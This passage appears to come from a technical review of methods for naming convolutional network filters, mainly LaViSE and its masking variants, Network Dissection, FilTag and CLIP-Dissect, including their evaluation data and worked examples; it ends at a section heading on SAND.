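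An unannotated word can also appear in the list without any visual evidence for it. In the "football" and "stadium" example, the explainer might recognise a football and place its output near "football". "Stadium" is close by because people write about the two together, so it could enter the list even if the filter never responds to stadiums. Checking whether the filter does respond to them requires a mask of the stadium, or at least a look at the active region.

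This is why Yang and colleagues ran their main test on Visual Genome, where they could withhold annotations from the explainer and still use them to check it. The raw collection has 80,138 object categories. Merging synonyms and dropping categories with fewer than 100 training images left 1,208, spread over 106,215 photographs. The 30% of categories they held out are therefore all fairly common.

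The test was also narrower than a search through GloVe's 400,000 words. Yang and colleagues distinguish between a user who knows which concepts might appear but has no annotations for them and a user who knows nothing in advance. The Visual Genome test imitates the first situation, with the 1,208 categories as the complete list of possible concepts. LaViSE may return either trained or held-out categories, which is harder than choosing among the held-out ones alone. The code Yang and colleagues published also comes with a fixed list of entities for discovering new concepts, which suggests that the user supplies the candidates in practice as well.

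To score the words, they calculate recall for each filter $u$ and each of its top-activating images $i$:

$$\mathrm{Recall}_{u,i} = \frac{|W_{u,i} \cap G_{u,i}|}{|G_{u,i}|}$$

$W_{u,i}$ is the list of words, and $G_{u,i}$ is the set of concepts whose annotation masks overlap the filter's active region in that image with an IoU above 0.04. The result is then averaged over all filters and images. The 0.04 threshold comes from Network Dissection, which applies it to areas pooled over a whole dataset. It is a looser test on a single image. Suppose an active region of 5,000 pixels is mostly on a lamp, but 2,000 of those pixels are on a wall that covers 25,000. The IoU with the wall is 2,000 / 28,000 ≈ 0.07, so "wall" counts as correct.

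A word counts as novel if it matches an annotated category that the explainer's training left out, so correct words outside the 1,208 categories never count. Only the labels were held out. The objects themselves were still in the training photographs, often inside the boxes of other objects. If "saucer" was held out and "cup" was not, the explainer was still trained on plenty of saucers inside boxes labelled "cup". This setup is realistic because every photo collection contains unlabelled objects, but naming such objects is easier than naming ones absent from the training images.

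Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the categories annotated. Recall of the held-out categories rose roughly in proportion to the share annotated, for lists of 1, 5, 10 and 20 words per filter. The scale on their chart runs only to 40%, so even lists of 20 words recovered less than half of the held-out categories.

Some of the rise in recall may occur because fewer categories are left to discover, 362 with 70% annotated compared with 1,087 with 10%. If ten concepts overlap an active region, about nine would be held out at 10% and three at 70%, so a single correct word would give a recall of 1/9 or 1/3. However, at 70% more trained words also compete for places in the list, which could lower recall. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from a real improvement in the explainer.

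For the politicians' photographs, Yang and colleagues again trained the explainer on 70% of the Visual Genome categories. They present the resulting word lists only as examples, since there are no annotations for calculating recall.

### Random weights and pretraining

An explainer trained on a hundred thousand photographs might return plausible words for any network it is attached to. To test for this, Yang and colleagues applied LaViSE to a network with random weights and to one trained on ImageNet, and compared the results.

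| Words per filter | Recall, trained network | Recall, random network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.373 | 0.034 |

If the candidates were the 1,208 Visual Genome categories, five words drawn at random would reach a recall of about 0.004, and twenty words about 0.017. The random network's recall is roughly twice as high but still very low, so the names do depend on what the network has learned.

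The test is less informative about individual filters because random weights disrupt the whole layer, and the explainer uses the whole layer. A name that described the image in general and had little to do with the target filter would also disappear. A stricter test would keep the trained network and the images but replace the target filter's similarity weights with another filter's. If the explainer still produced the same words, they would not be about the target filter.

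Recall is also lower in earlier layers. For the four stages of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, from last to first, top-5 recall is 0.226, 0.110, 0.086 and 0.042, with a separate explainer for each stage. Yang and colleagues attribute this to low-level features such as texture being harder to explain than objects. The vocabulary probably contributes too, since Visual Genome's object names include few words for edges or patches of colour.

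Yang and colleagues also used LaViSE to compare two ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise COCO's objects, one starting from random weights and the other from weights learned on ImageNet. The two networks classified about equally well, but LaViSE found 219 concepts in the pretrained network and 150 in the other. Both numbers are well above COCO's 80 labelled categories, so LaViSE named many of the filters after things outside those categories.

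The difference is plausible, because ImageNet covers many more kinds of object than COCO. But the counts are of words that LaViSE returned, with no check on how many were right, and "car" and "vehicle" would count as two concepts. The comparison also uses only one network of each kind. Yang and colleagues consider Network Dissection unsuitable for this analysis because it wouldn't capture new concepts. It does miss concepts outside Broden, but Bau and colleagues used it to compare differently trained networks by counting unique detectors.

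### Gender differences in COCO and in politicians' photographs

Filter names can also help describe a dataset. Yang and colleagues looked for differences between COCO's photographs of men and of women without using its object labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on existing gender annotations to tell the two groups apart, then used LaViSE to name its filters. For each filter, they compared the percentages of photographs of men and of women in which its activation exceeded its usual threshold $T_u$ at some position. They listed the filters with the largest gaps and their top words. Two of these words, "food" and "white", are not COCO categories.

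To see whether the names could be trusted, they calculated the same ratio in two ways. From COCO's labels, the gender ratio of an object class $c$ is

$$r_c = \frac{N_{\text{male},c}}{N_{\text{male},c} + N_{\text{female},c}}$$

where the counts are of training images that contain the object and either men or women, but not both. The corresponding ratio for a filter uses the images associated with that filter, and Yang and colleagues average it over all filters that share a name. If "tennis" is a good name, the filters called "tennis" should have about the same ratio as the class "tennis racket". They report that the two sets of ratios are highly correlated.

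This is reasonable evidence, since a filter wrongly named "tennis" would often have a different ratio. But it covers only names that correspond to a COCO class, and the method is attractive because it can give names that don't, like "food" and "white". Yang and colleagues also treat any ratio above 0.5 as a bias towards men, though they note that COCO as a whole is imbalanced. If 70% of its photographs of people showed men, a filter that responded to the same percentage of photographs in each group would have a ratio of 0.7. Their main comparison avoids this problem because it uses percentages within each group.

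Yang and colleagues compared the politicians' photographs by gender and by party. Men tended to show large crowds, and women showed more protest signs. Yang and colleagues draw on earlier research on political communication to connect the crowds with signalling competence and popularity, and the signs with trustworthiness and an interest in social welfare. The filters only support the claim that the groups' photographs differ visibly.

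A naming mistake is easy to overlook here. The percentages depend only on activations, so they would be the same whatever word LaViSE attached to the filter. A wrong name therefore misdescribes a real difference, and in a dataset without labels the error cannot be detected from the percentages.

### When a word is merely near

A single word can be hard to interpret, as the "white" filter shows. LaViSE's other words for it were "baseball" and "sleeve", and Yang and colleagues add that it also responds to people who aren't playing baseball, which suggests white sportswear or white sleeves. GloVe has one vector per spelling, so its vector for "white" mixes the colour with the surname and the word for a group of people. In an analysis of how photographs portray different people, someone who saw only the top word could easily take it in the wrong sense.

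Words can be close in an embedding for different reasons. "Vehicle", "bus" and "driver" turned up in the same list, though a bus is a kind of vehicle and a driver is someone found inside one. Opposites, such as "summer" and "winter", can also be close. The nearest word may not even refer to something visible. Yang and colleagues show that LaViSE returned "gourmet" for a filter that Network Dissection named "bakery shop", and "dining" for one named "balcony". Either word might be a helpful hint to someone looking at the pictures, but neither refers to something that could be outlined in them.

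Words for things common throughout the dataset cause a different problem. "Shirt" appears in three of the six example lists for the politicians' photographs, which is unsurprising when most of the pictures show people in shirts. The vote counts how often a word comes up for one filter but doesn't account for how often it comes up for all the others. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels neurons with CLIP-like encoders, addresses this by using contrastive examples to suppress common but distracting meanings and keep those specific to the neuron's activation. *ConceptFlow* (2025) computes a score between each filter and every concept on a fixed list instead of searching for neighbouring words.

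LaViSE also always finds a nearest word and has no cut-off for leaving a filter unnamed, so a filter that responds to nothing recognisable still gets a list of words. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) adds such a cut-off to another naming method because not every neuron can be expected to have a clear label. LaViSE's votes could serve the same purpose. A top word that came up for 24 of 25 images deserves more trust than one that came up for only 4, but a ranked list of words doesn't show the difference.

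## Filter attention against image masking and activation masking

Yang and colleagues compared filter attention with three simpler ways of specifying which filter LaViSE's explainer should name. All four use the same examined network, trained explainer, top-activating images and vote over words, and differ only in the activation maps that reach the explainer.

### Four inputs for one explainer

In the simplest baseline, the network processes the unmasked image, and the explainer receives every activation map unchanged. The target filter affects the result only through the choice of images, so two filters with the same top-activating images would get the same name.

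Image masking blanks the photograph outside the target filter's active region, and activation masking blanks all the filters' maps there. For image masking, Yang and colleagues set the pixels to zero after preprocessing. Preprocessing for ImageNet networks normally includes subtracting the average colour. If theirs did, the blanked area is a neutral grey rather than black.

The four-cell example used to explain filter attention also shows how activation masking differs. If the target's threshold is 0.5, its active region is the first two cells. This version of the example adds filter E.

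| Filter | Activation map | After activation masking | After filter attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | (6, 2, 0, 0) | (6, 2, 0, 0) | (6, 2, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| D | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (1.26, 1.26, 1.26, 1.26) |
| E | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 1.26, 0, 0) |

Activation masking removes D's response in the last two cells and leaves every response in the first two at full strength, because it selects locations. Filter attention selects whole filters, so it weakens D in every cell. It also cuts E to about a third because E responds only where the target is weak.

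Activation masking also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 2, the active region would shrink to the first cell and E would disappear from the input. Filter attention doesn't use a threshold, so its output wouldn't change.

Activation masking confuses two filters more easily than filter attention does. It uses only the outline of the active region, so two filters with the same outline in a photograph give the explainer identical input, however different their values inside it. Filter attention produces identical input only if the two maps are exact multiples of each other. An advantage of activation masking is that its output is zero outside one region, like the explainer's training examples.

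Yang and colleagues trace activation masking to Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, but the original is quite different. Zhang and colleagues change how a network trains, so that each filter in a late layer comes to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. For each photograph, the network finds the peak $\mu$ of a filter's map and multiplies the map by a template centred there:

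$$T_\mu(i,j) = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert (i,j) - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the width of the grid, $\tau$ is a constant, and the double bars give the number of steps from the peak along rows and columns. Negative results become zero. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 4. On a 7 by 7 grid, a cell one step from the peak would get a factor of 1 − 4/7 ≈ 0.43, and a cell two steps away would get 1 − 8/7, which is negative. Only the peak and its four direct neighbours would keep a nonzero factor, so a filter that peaks on the head would pass on nothing from the legs.

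In an interpretable CNN, each filter has its own template, whereas Yang and colleagues used the active region of one filter to mask all the others, in a network trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues also left residual networks out of their tests, because the connections that skip layers tend to mix the patterns of different filters in one map, but Yang and colleagues ran their whole comparison on residual networks. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how LaViSE compares with interpretable CNNs.

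### What the raters and the annotations measure

The human ratings come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw 15 photographs from the reference dataset for each filter, with the active regions highlighted. At least three workers rated each filter. Yang and colleagues took the median of their scores and averaged the medians over the filters. Top-1 precision is the share of filters whose first word fits, and top-5 precision is the share of the first five words that fit.

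The automatic measure is the recall described earlier, which counts a concept as correct if its annotation mask overlaps the active region with an IoU above 0.04.

In one setting, a ResNet-18 trained on COCO, and COCO was also the reference dataset for the explainer. In the others, a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the explainer learned from Visual Genome. Yang and colleagues consider two different datasets the more realistic case, since users will often not have the data on which a network was trained. These are the human ratings of the first word:

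| Examined layer | Unmasked image | Image masking | Activation masking | Filter attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on COCO, last stage | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, last stage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, last stage | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, third stage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

And this is the automatic recall for lists of five words:

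| Examined layer | Unmasked image | Image masking | Activation masking | Filter attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on COCO, last stage | 0.599 | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.675 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, last stage | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.273 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, last stage | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.199 | 0.226 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, third stage | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 0.110 |

The COCO setting barely tests whether a method can find the right region, since words that describe the whole photograph fit two thirds of the filters. This is probably because COCO labels only 80 kinds of object and a filter's top-activating images often share one of them. On ImageNet, whole photographs and masked photographs both produce almost no acceptable names.

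Compared with filter attention, those names did worse with raters than on recall. For the ResNet-18 on ImageNet, raters accepted none of the first words from image masking, but image masking's recall was two thirds of filter attention's. Visual Genome labels up to 47 kinds of object in one photograph, many with large boxes, so common words such as "wall" or "man" can often pass the lenient IoU cut-off. Raters looked for something the highlighted patches had in common, which is closer to what a name should describe.

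Yang and colleagues also report top-5 recall based on human ratings, which is hard to interpret. They say that raters generally give higher scores because synonyms are accepted, but human recall exceeds automatic recall in only 8 of the 16 cases. For filter attention on ImageNet, human recall is 0.159 with the ResNet-18 and 0.583 with the last stage of the ResNet-50, although top-5 precision is slightly higher with the ResNet-18 (0.340 against 0.274).

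### Selecting places or selecting filters

Three of the four inputs can be arranged by what they restrict. The figures are human ratings of the first word for the ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| | All places kept | Active region only |
|---|---|---|
| All filters at full strength | 0.02 (unmasked image) | 0.34 (activation masking) |
| Filters weighted by similarity | 0.44 (filter attention) | not tested |

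Either restriction is far better than none. A filter with a high similarity weight responds mostly in the same places as the target, so filter attention also selects places to some extent. The combination in the empty cell would be easy to try. In the example, it would turn D into (1.26, 1.26, 0, 0). If it scored higher than filter attention, the surroundings that filter attention keeps would be harmful. A lower score would suggest that they help the explainer, as Yang and colleagues suspect, since they credit filter attention with capturing more context.

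Filter attention beats activation masking by much less than it beats image masking. On ImageNet, it leads activation masking by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.02 in the ratings of the first word, and image masking by 0.44, 0.41 and 0.26. Its lead over activation masking is even smaller when all five words are considered. With the ResNet-18, raters accepted 34.0% of the words from filter attention and 31.6% of those from activation masking, or about 1.7 and 1.6 words per list. So filter attention mainly helps to put a good word first, and someone who reads all five words would hardly notice the difference.

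The two methods are nearly tied in the third stage of the ResNet-50, where activation masking has a recall of 0.210 and filter attention 0.207 with 20 words per filter. Yang and colleagues suggest that filter attention makes better use of several filters together in later layers. They also expect activation masking to do less well in practice than its recall suggests, and cite the human ratings. But the human ratings in that stage are also close, at 0.26 against 0.24 for the first word and 0.156 against 0.148 for five. The third stage's 14 by 14 grid may also contribute to the tie, because it lets an active region follow an object more closely and leave out more of the background.

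Yang and colleagues give no error bars and do not make clear how many filters the raters judged. At 15 photographs per filter, the 7,000 to 15,000 photographs they report for each setting would cover roughly 500 to 1,000 filters. However, all 16 figures for top-5 precision are multiples of 0.002, as they would be if averaged over 100 filters with five words each. If there were 100 filters, the lead of 0.10 amounts to ten filters and the leads of 0.02 to two. If the ratings of the two methods are treated as independent, the difference between 0.44 and 0.34 would have a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 filters and 0.03 with 512. This difference, the largest in the table, could then be due to chance with 100 filters but is unlikely to be with 512.

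Filter attention beats activation masking in 23 of 24 comparisons, across six measures in each of four settings. The comparisons aren't independent, since the measures partly score the same words and two of the settings use the same network. Still, a real but modest advantage seems the most likely explanation.

The raters saw the thresholded active region highlighted, and the automatic measure uses the same region to decide which concepts are correct. This should help image masking and activation masking, which restrict the input to exactly this region. Filter attention did better without using the threshold at all, which makes its lead more convincing. However, the lenient IoU cut-off in the automatic measure may favour filter attention, because the cut-off accepts large objects that lie mostly outside the region, and filter attention passes on more of the surroundings.

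The 0.5% threshold could also have worsened activation masking's results. Yang and colleagues took it from Network Dissection so that all the methods would use the same value, and they don't report trying other values. A looser threshold would keep more cells and might have given better names.

### Network Dissection with the same kind of raters

Yang and colleagues also compared LaViSE, with filter attention, to Network Dissection. Raters judged whether each name fitted, and also saw the names from both methods side by side in random order and rated them against each other.

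| Examined layer | Reference dataset | Top-1 precision, Network Dissection | Top-1 precision, LaViSE | Preferred Network Dissection | Preferred LaViSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on Places365, last stage | Broden | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 on COCO, last stage | COCO | 0.42 | 0.70 | 12% | 49% |
| ResNet-50 on COCO, last stage | COCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 12% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, last stage | Visual Genome | 0.24 | 0.46 | 18% | 42% |
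| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, third stage | Visual Genome | 0.20 | 0.26 | 12% | 28% |

Places365 is a collection of photographs of places. The preferences in each row add up to between 40% and 68%, so the remaining ratings presumably favoured neither name. That was the most common result in the third stage of the ResNet-50.

On the Places365 network with Broden, which is Network Dissection's own setting, the difference in precision is only 0.04, but raters still preferred LaViSE's names more often. In some of Yang and colleagues' examples, Network Dissection named three filters "greenhouse", "ice skating rink" and "aqueduct", while LaViSE named them "plant", "stairs" and "bridge". Raters may have preferred LaViSE's names because it is easier to check highlighted patches for a plant or a bridge than for a whole greenhouse or aqueduct.

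The gap between LaViSE and Network Dissection is widest on COCO, but filter attention explains only a small part of it. With the ResNet-18, LaViSE's explainer reached 0.66 from unmasked photographs, compared with 0.42 for Network Dissection, and filter attention added another 0.04. Most of the improvement must therefore come from replacing mask matching with an explainer that learned from labelled examples. The vocabulary may matter too, since Network Dissection can choose only among COCO's 80 objects, while LaViSE can return other words.

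On ImageNet, the choice of region does matter. For the last stage of the ResNet-50, the explainer scored 0.46 with filter attention but 0.10 with unmasked photographs, which is below Network Dissection's 0.24. However, Visual Genome's rectangular masks put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because an active region that covers an object perfectly still has a low IoU with a box that also contains a lot of background. The explainer learned from the same boxes, but it could average over many examples of each object with varying backgrounds.

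Yang and colleagues also don't state how they treated filters whose best IoU was below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. If they counted those filters as wrong, part of LaViSE's lead comes from always returning a word.

### Why blanked photographs give poor names

Research on image classifiers helps to explain why image masking fails. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50 classified what was left. Its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, whereas a sensible classifier would make its best guess from the remaining pixels. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most predictions had little to do with its content.

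Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first, so lost information alone doesn't explain the effect. The results were similar for a ResNet-18, and for squares filled with the dataset's average colour, which LaViSE's image masking probably also uses. The effect was weaker for very large squares.

Another experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to LaViSE's task, because the network had to recognise objects that were still in view. They blanked the people in 21,634 COCO photographs, but left any area inside another object's box intact, and compared the other objects that a network reported before and after. The list changed more for a ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and can leave some of them out of the computation. So blanking one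 part of a photograph can change what a convolutional network reports about the rest.

Scattered squares are an unusually harmful pattern, though. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as they greyed out more and more of each image. Averaged over all amounts of masking, accuracy was 0.240 when they masked squares in random order and 0.374 when they masked the most relevant squares first, even though removing the relevant parts first should hurt accuracy more. They explain that relevant squares tend to lie together, so the masked image looks less like a maze. LaViSE's masks also usually leave connected patches, so the masked images are unlikely to look like crossword puzzles. However, these masks also remove much of the photograph. An active region of 5 out of 49 grid cells leaves about a tenth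 of it.

The outline of a mask can also mislead a network. When Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out or blacked out a pair of sunglasses, the sunglasses-shaped hole still helped the network name them. To measure this effect, they cut each mask into quarters, moved the quarters to opposite corners and compared the accuracy. In LaViSE, the outline comes from a coarse grid and rarely follows an object, so it is less likely to reveal the right name, though it could still suggest a wrong one.

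Balasubramanian and Feizi also show that, after the first block of a ResNet-50, filters that detect edges respond strongly along the border of a blanked area. The blanked area itself has non-zero activations after a few layers. This is a particular problem for LaViSE because its explainer trained only on intact photographs. Image masking gives it activations computed from a damaged photograph, including responses to grey areas and false edges where it received zeros in training.

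Missingness bias can't be the whole explanation, because unmasked photographs have no blank areas and did almost as badly with raters on ImageNet. They scored 0.02, 0.10 and 0.00, compared with 0.00, 0.05 and 0.00 for image masking. Unmasked photographs presumably fail because nothing in the input shows which part of the scene matters. Image masking does show this, but the damage from blanking may cancel the benefit. The balance differs between networks. In the last stage of the ResNet-50, masking the image roughly halved the automatic recall, from 0.160 to 0.084. For the ResNet-18, recall hardly changed (0.182 and 0.181), although Jain and colleagues found the bias in that network too.

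Training can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet with half of the squares missing from its training images, its predictions became much more stable. LaViSE is meant to explain a network as it is, so retraining the examined network would defeat its purpose. But one could retrain only the explainer, using the unchanged network's responses to blanked photographs. Yang and colleagues didn't do this, so they tested image masking with an explainer trained on a different kind of input.

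The alternative is to remove pixels without leaving a visible hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking does this for a convolutional network without retraining. At each convolutional or pooling layer, it works as follows:

1. Set the values outside the mask to zero, then fill a narrow border around the kept region with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't meet a sudden edge.
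2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Update the mask. An output position stays if at least one of its inputs was inside the old mask, and the next layer discards the rest.

At the final averaging step, the method divides by the share of positions that remain, so a small region doesn't produce weak activations merely because of its size. When squares were removed in random order, average accuracy was 0.240 with grey filling and 0.577 with this method. When the removed regions were irregular segments that followed the image content, it was 0.463 with grey filling and 0.551 with this method. Much of the accuracy loss with squares therefore came from the grey filling, not the missing content.

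Layer masking would make the comparison with activation masking more informative, because it excludes the information about the surroundings that activation masking lets through. If layer masking produced equally good names, the explainer wouldn't need that information. If it produced worse names, part of activation masking's success would come from pixels outside the region being described. Nobody appears to have published this test or repeated the original comparison, so the figures for all four inputs come from one paper. The failure of image masking may also be specific to LaViSE's explainer, since SAND, a later naming method, succeeds with masked images.

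## CLIP-Dissect and SAND: whole images against masked images

Two of the researchers behind SAND, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, had earlier built CLIP-Dissect. Both methods name filters with CLIP, but CLIP-Dissect does not use information about where in an image a filter responds. Comparing them is a second test of whether masking helps, this time with CLIP in place of LaViSE's explainer.

### FilTag: class labels as names

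If the images have class labels, naming a filter from whole images doesn't even require CLIP. Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, tag each filter with the classes whose images activate it most. Their method, FilTag, rescales the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1 and averages each filter's map over its positions. It then averages the results over all images of a class:

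$$z_c(i) = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{d \in D_c} \bar a(i, d)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of images of class $c$, and $\bar a(i,d)$ is the average activation of filter $i$ on image $d$. For each class, FilTag finds the layer's filters with the highest $z_c$ and tags them with the class name. The user chooses how many filters to tag per class.

Nguyen and colleagues' main example is VGG16, an older classifier with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names is used to tag one filter, a filter gets about two tags on average. Filter 288 got "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", which all have black and yellow or orange patterns. Filter 95 got "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade", which suggests a trapezoid. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 100 filters by hand and found that the tags had something in common for 88 of them.

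Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the filters that a new image activates are tagged with the image's class. When each class could tag a quarter of the filters in a layer, the right class was among the 50 most frequent tags in 80% of cases. But each class would then tag 128 of the 512 filters in the last layer, giving each filter 250 tags on average, too many to be useful as a name. They acknowledge this trade-off.

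FilTag can't return "yellow and black" or "trapezoid", because neither is a class. The reader has to infer them from the tags, as with Mu and Andreas's list of sports grounds. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, and give ears, wings and legs as examples of what it can't describe. Because the rescaling treats all filters in a layer alike, a filter that outputs large numbers for almost any image could also collect tags from many unrelated classes. Network Dissection avoids this by giving each filter its own threshold.

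### How CLIP-Dissect scores a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replace the class labels with any list of words. In most of their experiments the list is the 20,000 most common English words, and the probe images need no labels. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP turns each probe image into a vector $I_i$ and each word into a vector $T_j$. The products $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$ form a table with one row per image and one column per word.
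2. The examined network processes the same images. For each filter, CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map over its positions, which leaves one number per image.
3. The filter's name is the word whose column best matches the filter's list of numbers.

The table doesn't depend on the network being examined, so CLIP has to process the images and words only once. Oikarinen and Weng named every filter in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

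The averaging in step 2 removes all information about location. On a 7 by 7 grid, a filter that outputs 4.9 in one cell and zero elsewhere has the same average as one that outputs 0.1 in all 49 cells. So the top-activating images may include some where the filter responds strongly to one small object and others where it responds weakly everywhere.

The choice of measure for the match in step 3 makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng compared several measures on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each output stands for one class and the correct answer is the class name. Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers found the right class for only 15.9% of outputs. They think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the filter, which are the great majority for most filters.

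Their preferred measure is soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or SoftWPMI. Pointwise mutual information compares how well a word fits particular images with how well it fits images in general. CLIP-Dissect first converts each row of the table into probabilities that add up to 1 over all words:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{10 P_{i,m}}}{\sum_n e^{10 P_{i,n}}}$$

With the settings that Oikarinen and Weng chose, the score of word $t_m$ for a filter is

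$$\log \prod_i \big(1 - w_i + w_i\, p(t_m \mid x_i)\big) - \log p(t_m)$$

The weight $w_i$ represents the probability that image $i$ shows what the filter detects. It falls evenly from 0.998 for the top-activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The last term, $p(t_m)$, is the average of the same product over all the filters in the layer. The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between how well the word fits this filter's images and how well it fits those of a typical filter in the layer.

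If a word doesn't fit an image at all, the factor for that image is $1 - w_i$. This is 0.002 for the top image but 0.03 for the hundredth, so a mismatch far down the list lowers the word's score less. Without this softening, a near-zero probability for one image could rule out a word that fits the other 99.

Suppose a filter detects lamps, and only three images count, with weights of 0.998, 0.984 and 0.97. Images 1 and 2 show a lamp in a bedroom, and image 3 shows one on an office desk.

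| Word | Probability, image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Product | Layer average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 15 |
| bedroom | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0037 | 0.001 | 3.7 |
| indoors | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.047 | 0.02 | 2.3 |

For "lamp", image 1 contributes 1 − 0.998 + 0.998 × 0.30 ≈ 0.301, and the three factors multiply to 0.030. "Indoors" fits these images best, but it also fits the images of many other filters, so it has the lowest ratio. "Lamp" has the highest ratio and is chosen. Unlike this method, LaViSE's vote does not correct for words that suit the whole layer.

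"Bedroom" ranks below "lamp" only because image 3 shows an office. If image 3 had also shown a bedroom, and "bedroom" had a probability of 0.30 there, "bedroom" would have the same product as "lamp" and a ratio of about 30. CLIP-Dissect would then call the filter "bedroom", although the filter itself hadn't changed.

### Naming without annotations

CLIP-Dissect needs no annotations because CLIP supplies the link between images and words. Adding a concept takes one more line in a text file.

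CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 95.0% of the ResNet-50's final outputs when it used ImageNet's class names as the word list and SoftWPMI as the measure. The list of 20,000 common words lacked many of the right names, but the names CLIP-Dissect chose from it were still closer in meaning to the right ones than Network Dissection's were. On a ResNet-18 trained on places, where both methods chose from the Broden concepts, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58.1% of the 267 outputs whose class Broden covers, and Network Dissection for 43.8%.

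CLIP-Dissect can find the right name for a concept even when no probe image shows it. Oikarinen and Weng used probe images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that contains no dogs or birds, and still got the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. For example, the method correctly named two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably those pictures resemble herons slightly more than most of CIFAR-100 does, both to the examined network and to CLIP. A name from CLIP-Dissect is therefore no evidence that the named thing appears in the probe images.

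All these tests use the final layer, whose outputs have no grid of positions and stand for categories of whole photographs, so a method that ignores location loses nothing there. Filters in convolutional layers have no correct names to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators look at the ten top-activating images for 50 random filters in each of five layers of two networks. The evaluators gave a name 1 point if it fitted most of the images, half a point for a partial fit and none otherwise. The average was 0.655, with the best results in the first layer (0.805 and 0.815) and the worst in the third stage of the ResNet-18 (0.410).

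In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, the names averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement. Words drawn at random averaged 2.61, so the raters were either lenient or not very careful. Raters in both studies judged whether the name fitted the images, not the part the filter responded to, so "bedroom" would have passed for the lamp filter.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest trusting names that score above 0.16. The two evaluators' ratings averaged 0.75 for names above this cut-off and 0.53 for names below it. By that standard, 69.7% of the filters in the ResNet-18 and 77.8% in the ResNet-50 have a usable name. The evaluators' ratings also determined the cut-off, so it has the same blind spot for background objects.

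### Names taken from the background

Oikarinen and Weng call the lack of spatial information the main limitation of CLIP-Dissect compared with earlier work, and some of their examples show its effect. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect named one filter "underwater" although it probably detects blue, and another "zebra" although it probably detects stripes. The human annotators also wrote "underwater" for the blue filter. CLIP-Dissect missed that a third filter responds to white backgrounds, but even without access to the activation pattern, it correctly identified a filter that responds to text.

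The word list adds to the problem, since many common English words describe the situation in a photograph rather than a visible thing in it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-50 over 100 resamplings of the data. CLIP-Dissect tended to choose more abstract words, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". It also found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding". That word is a good clue that a filter has to do with birds, but it names an activity, and the filter may well respond to a beak or a branch.

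Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness in other methods that rely on strongly activating examples. They report that the names these methods produce are often too broad or misleading because they reflect whatever dominates the images, even if it has nothing to do with the filter's response. Using more images doesn't necessarily help. If lamps and beds appear together throughout the probe dataset, a hundred photographs will contain both, just as ten would.

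### What SAND adds

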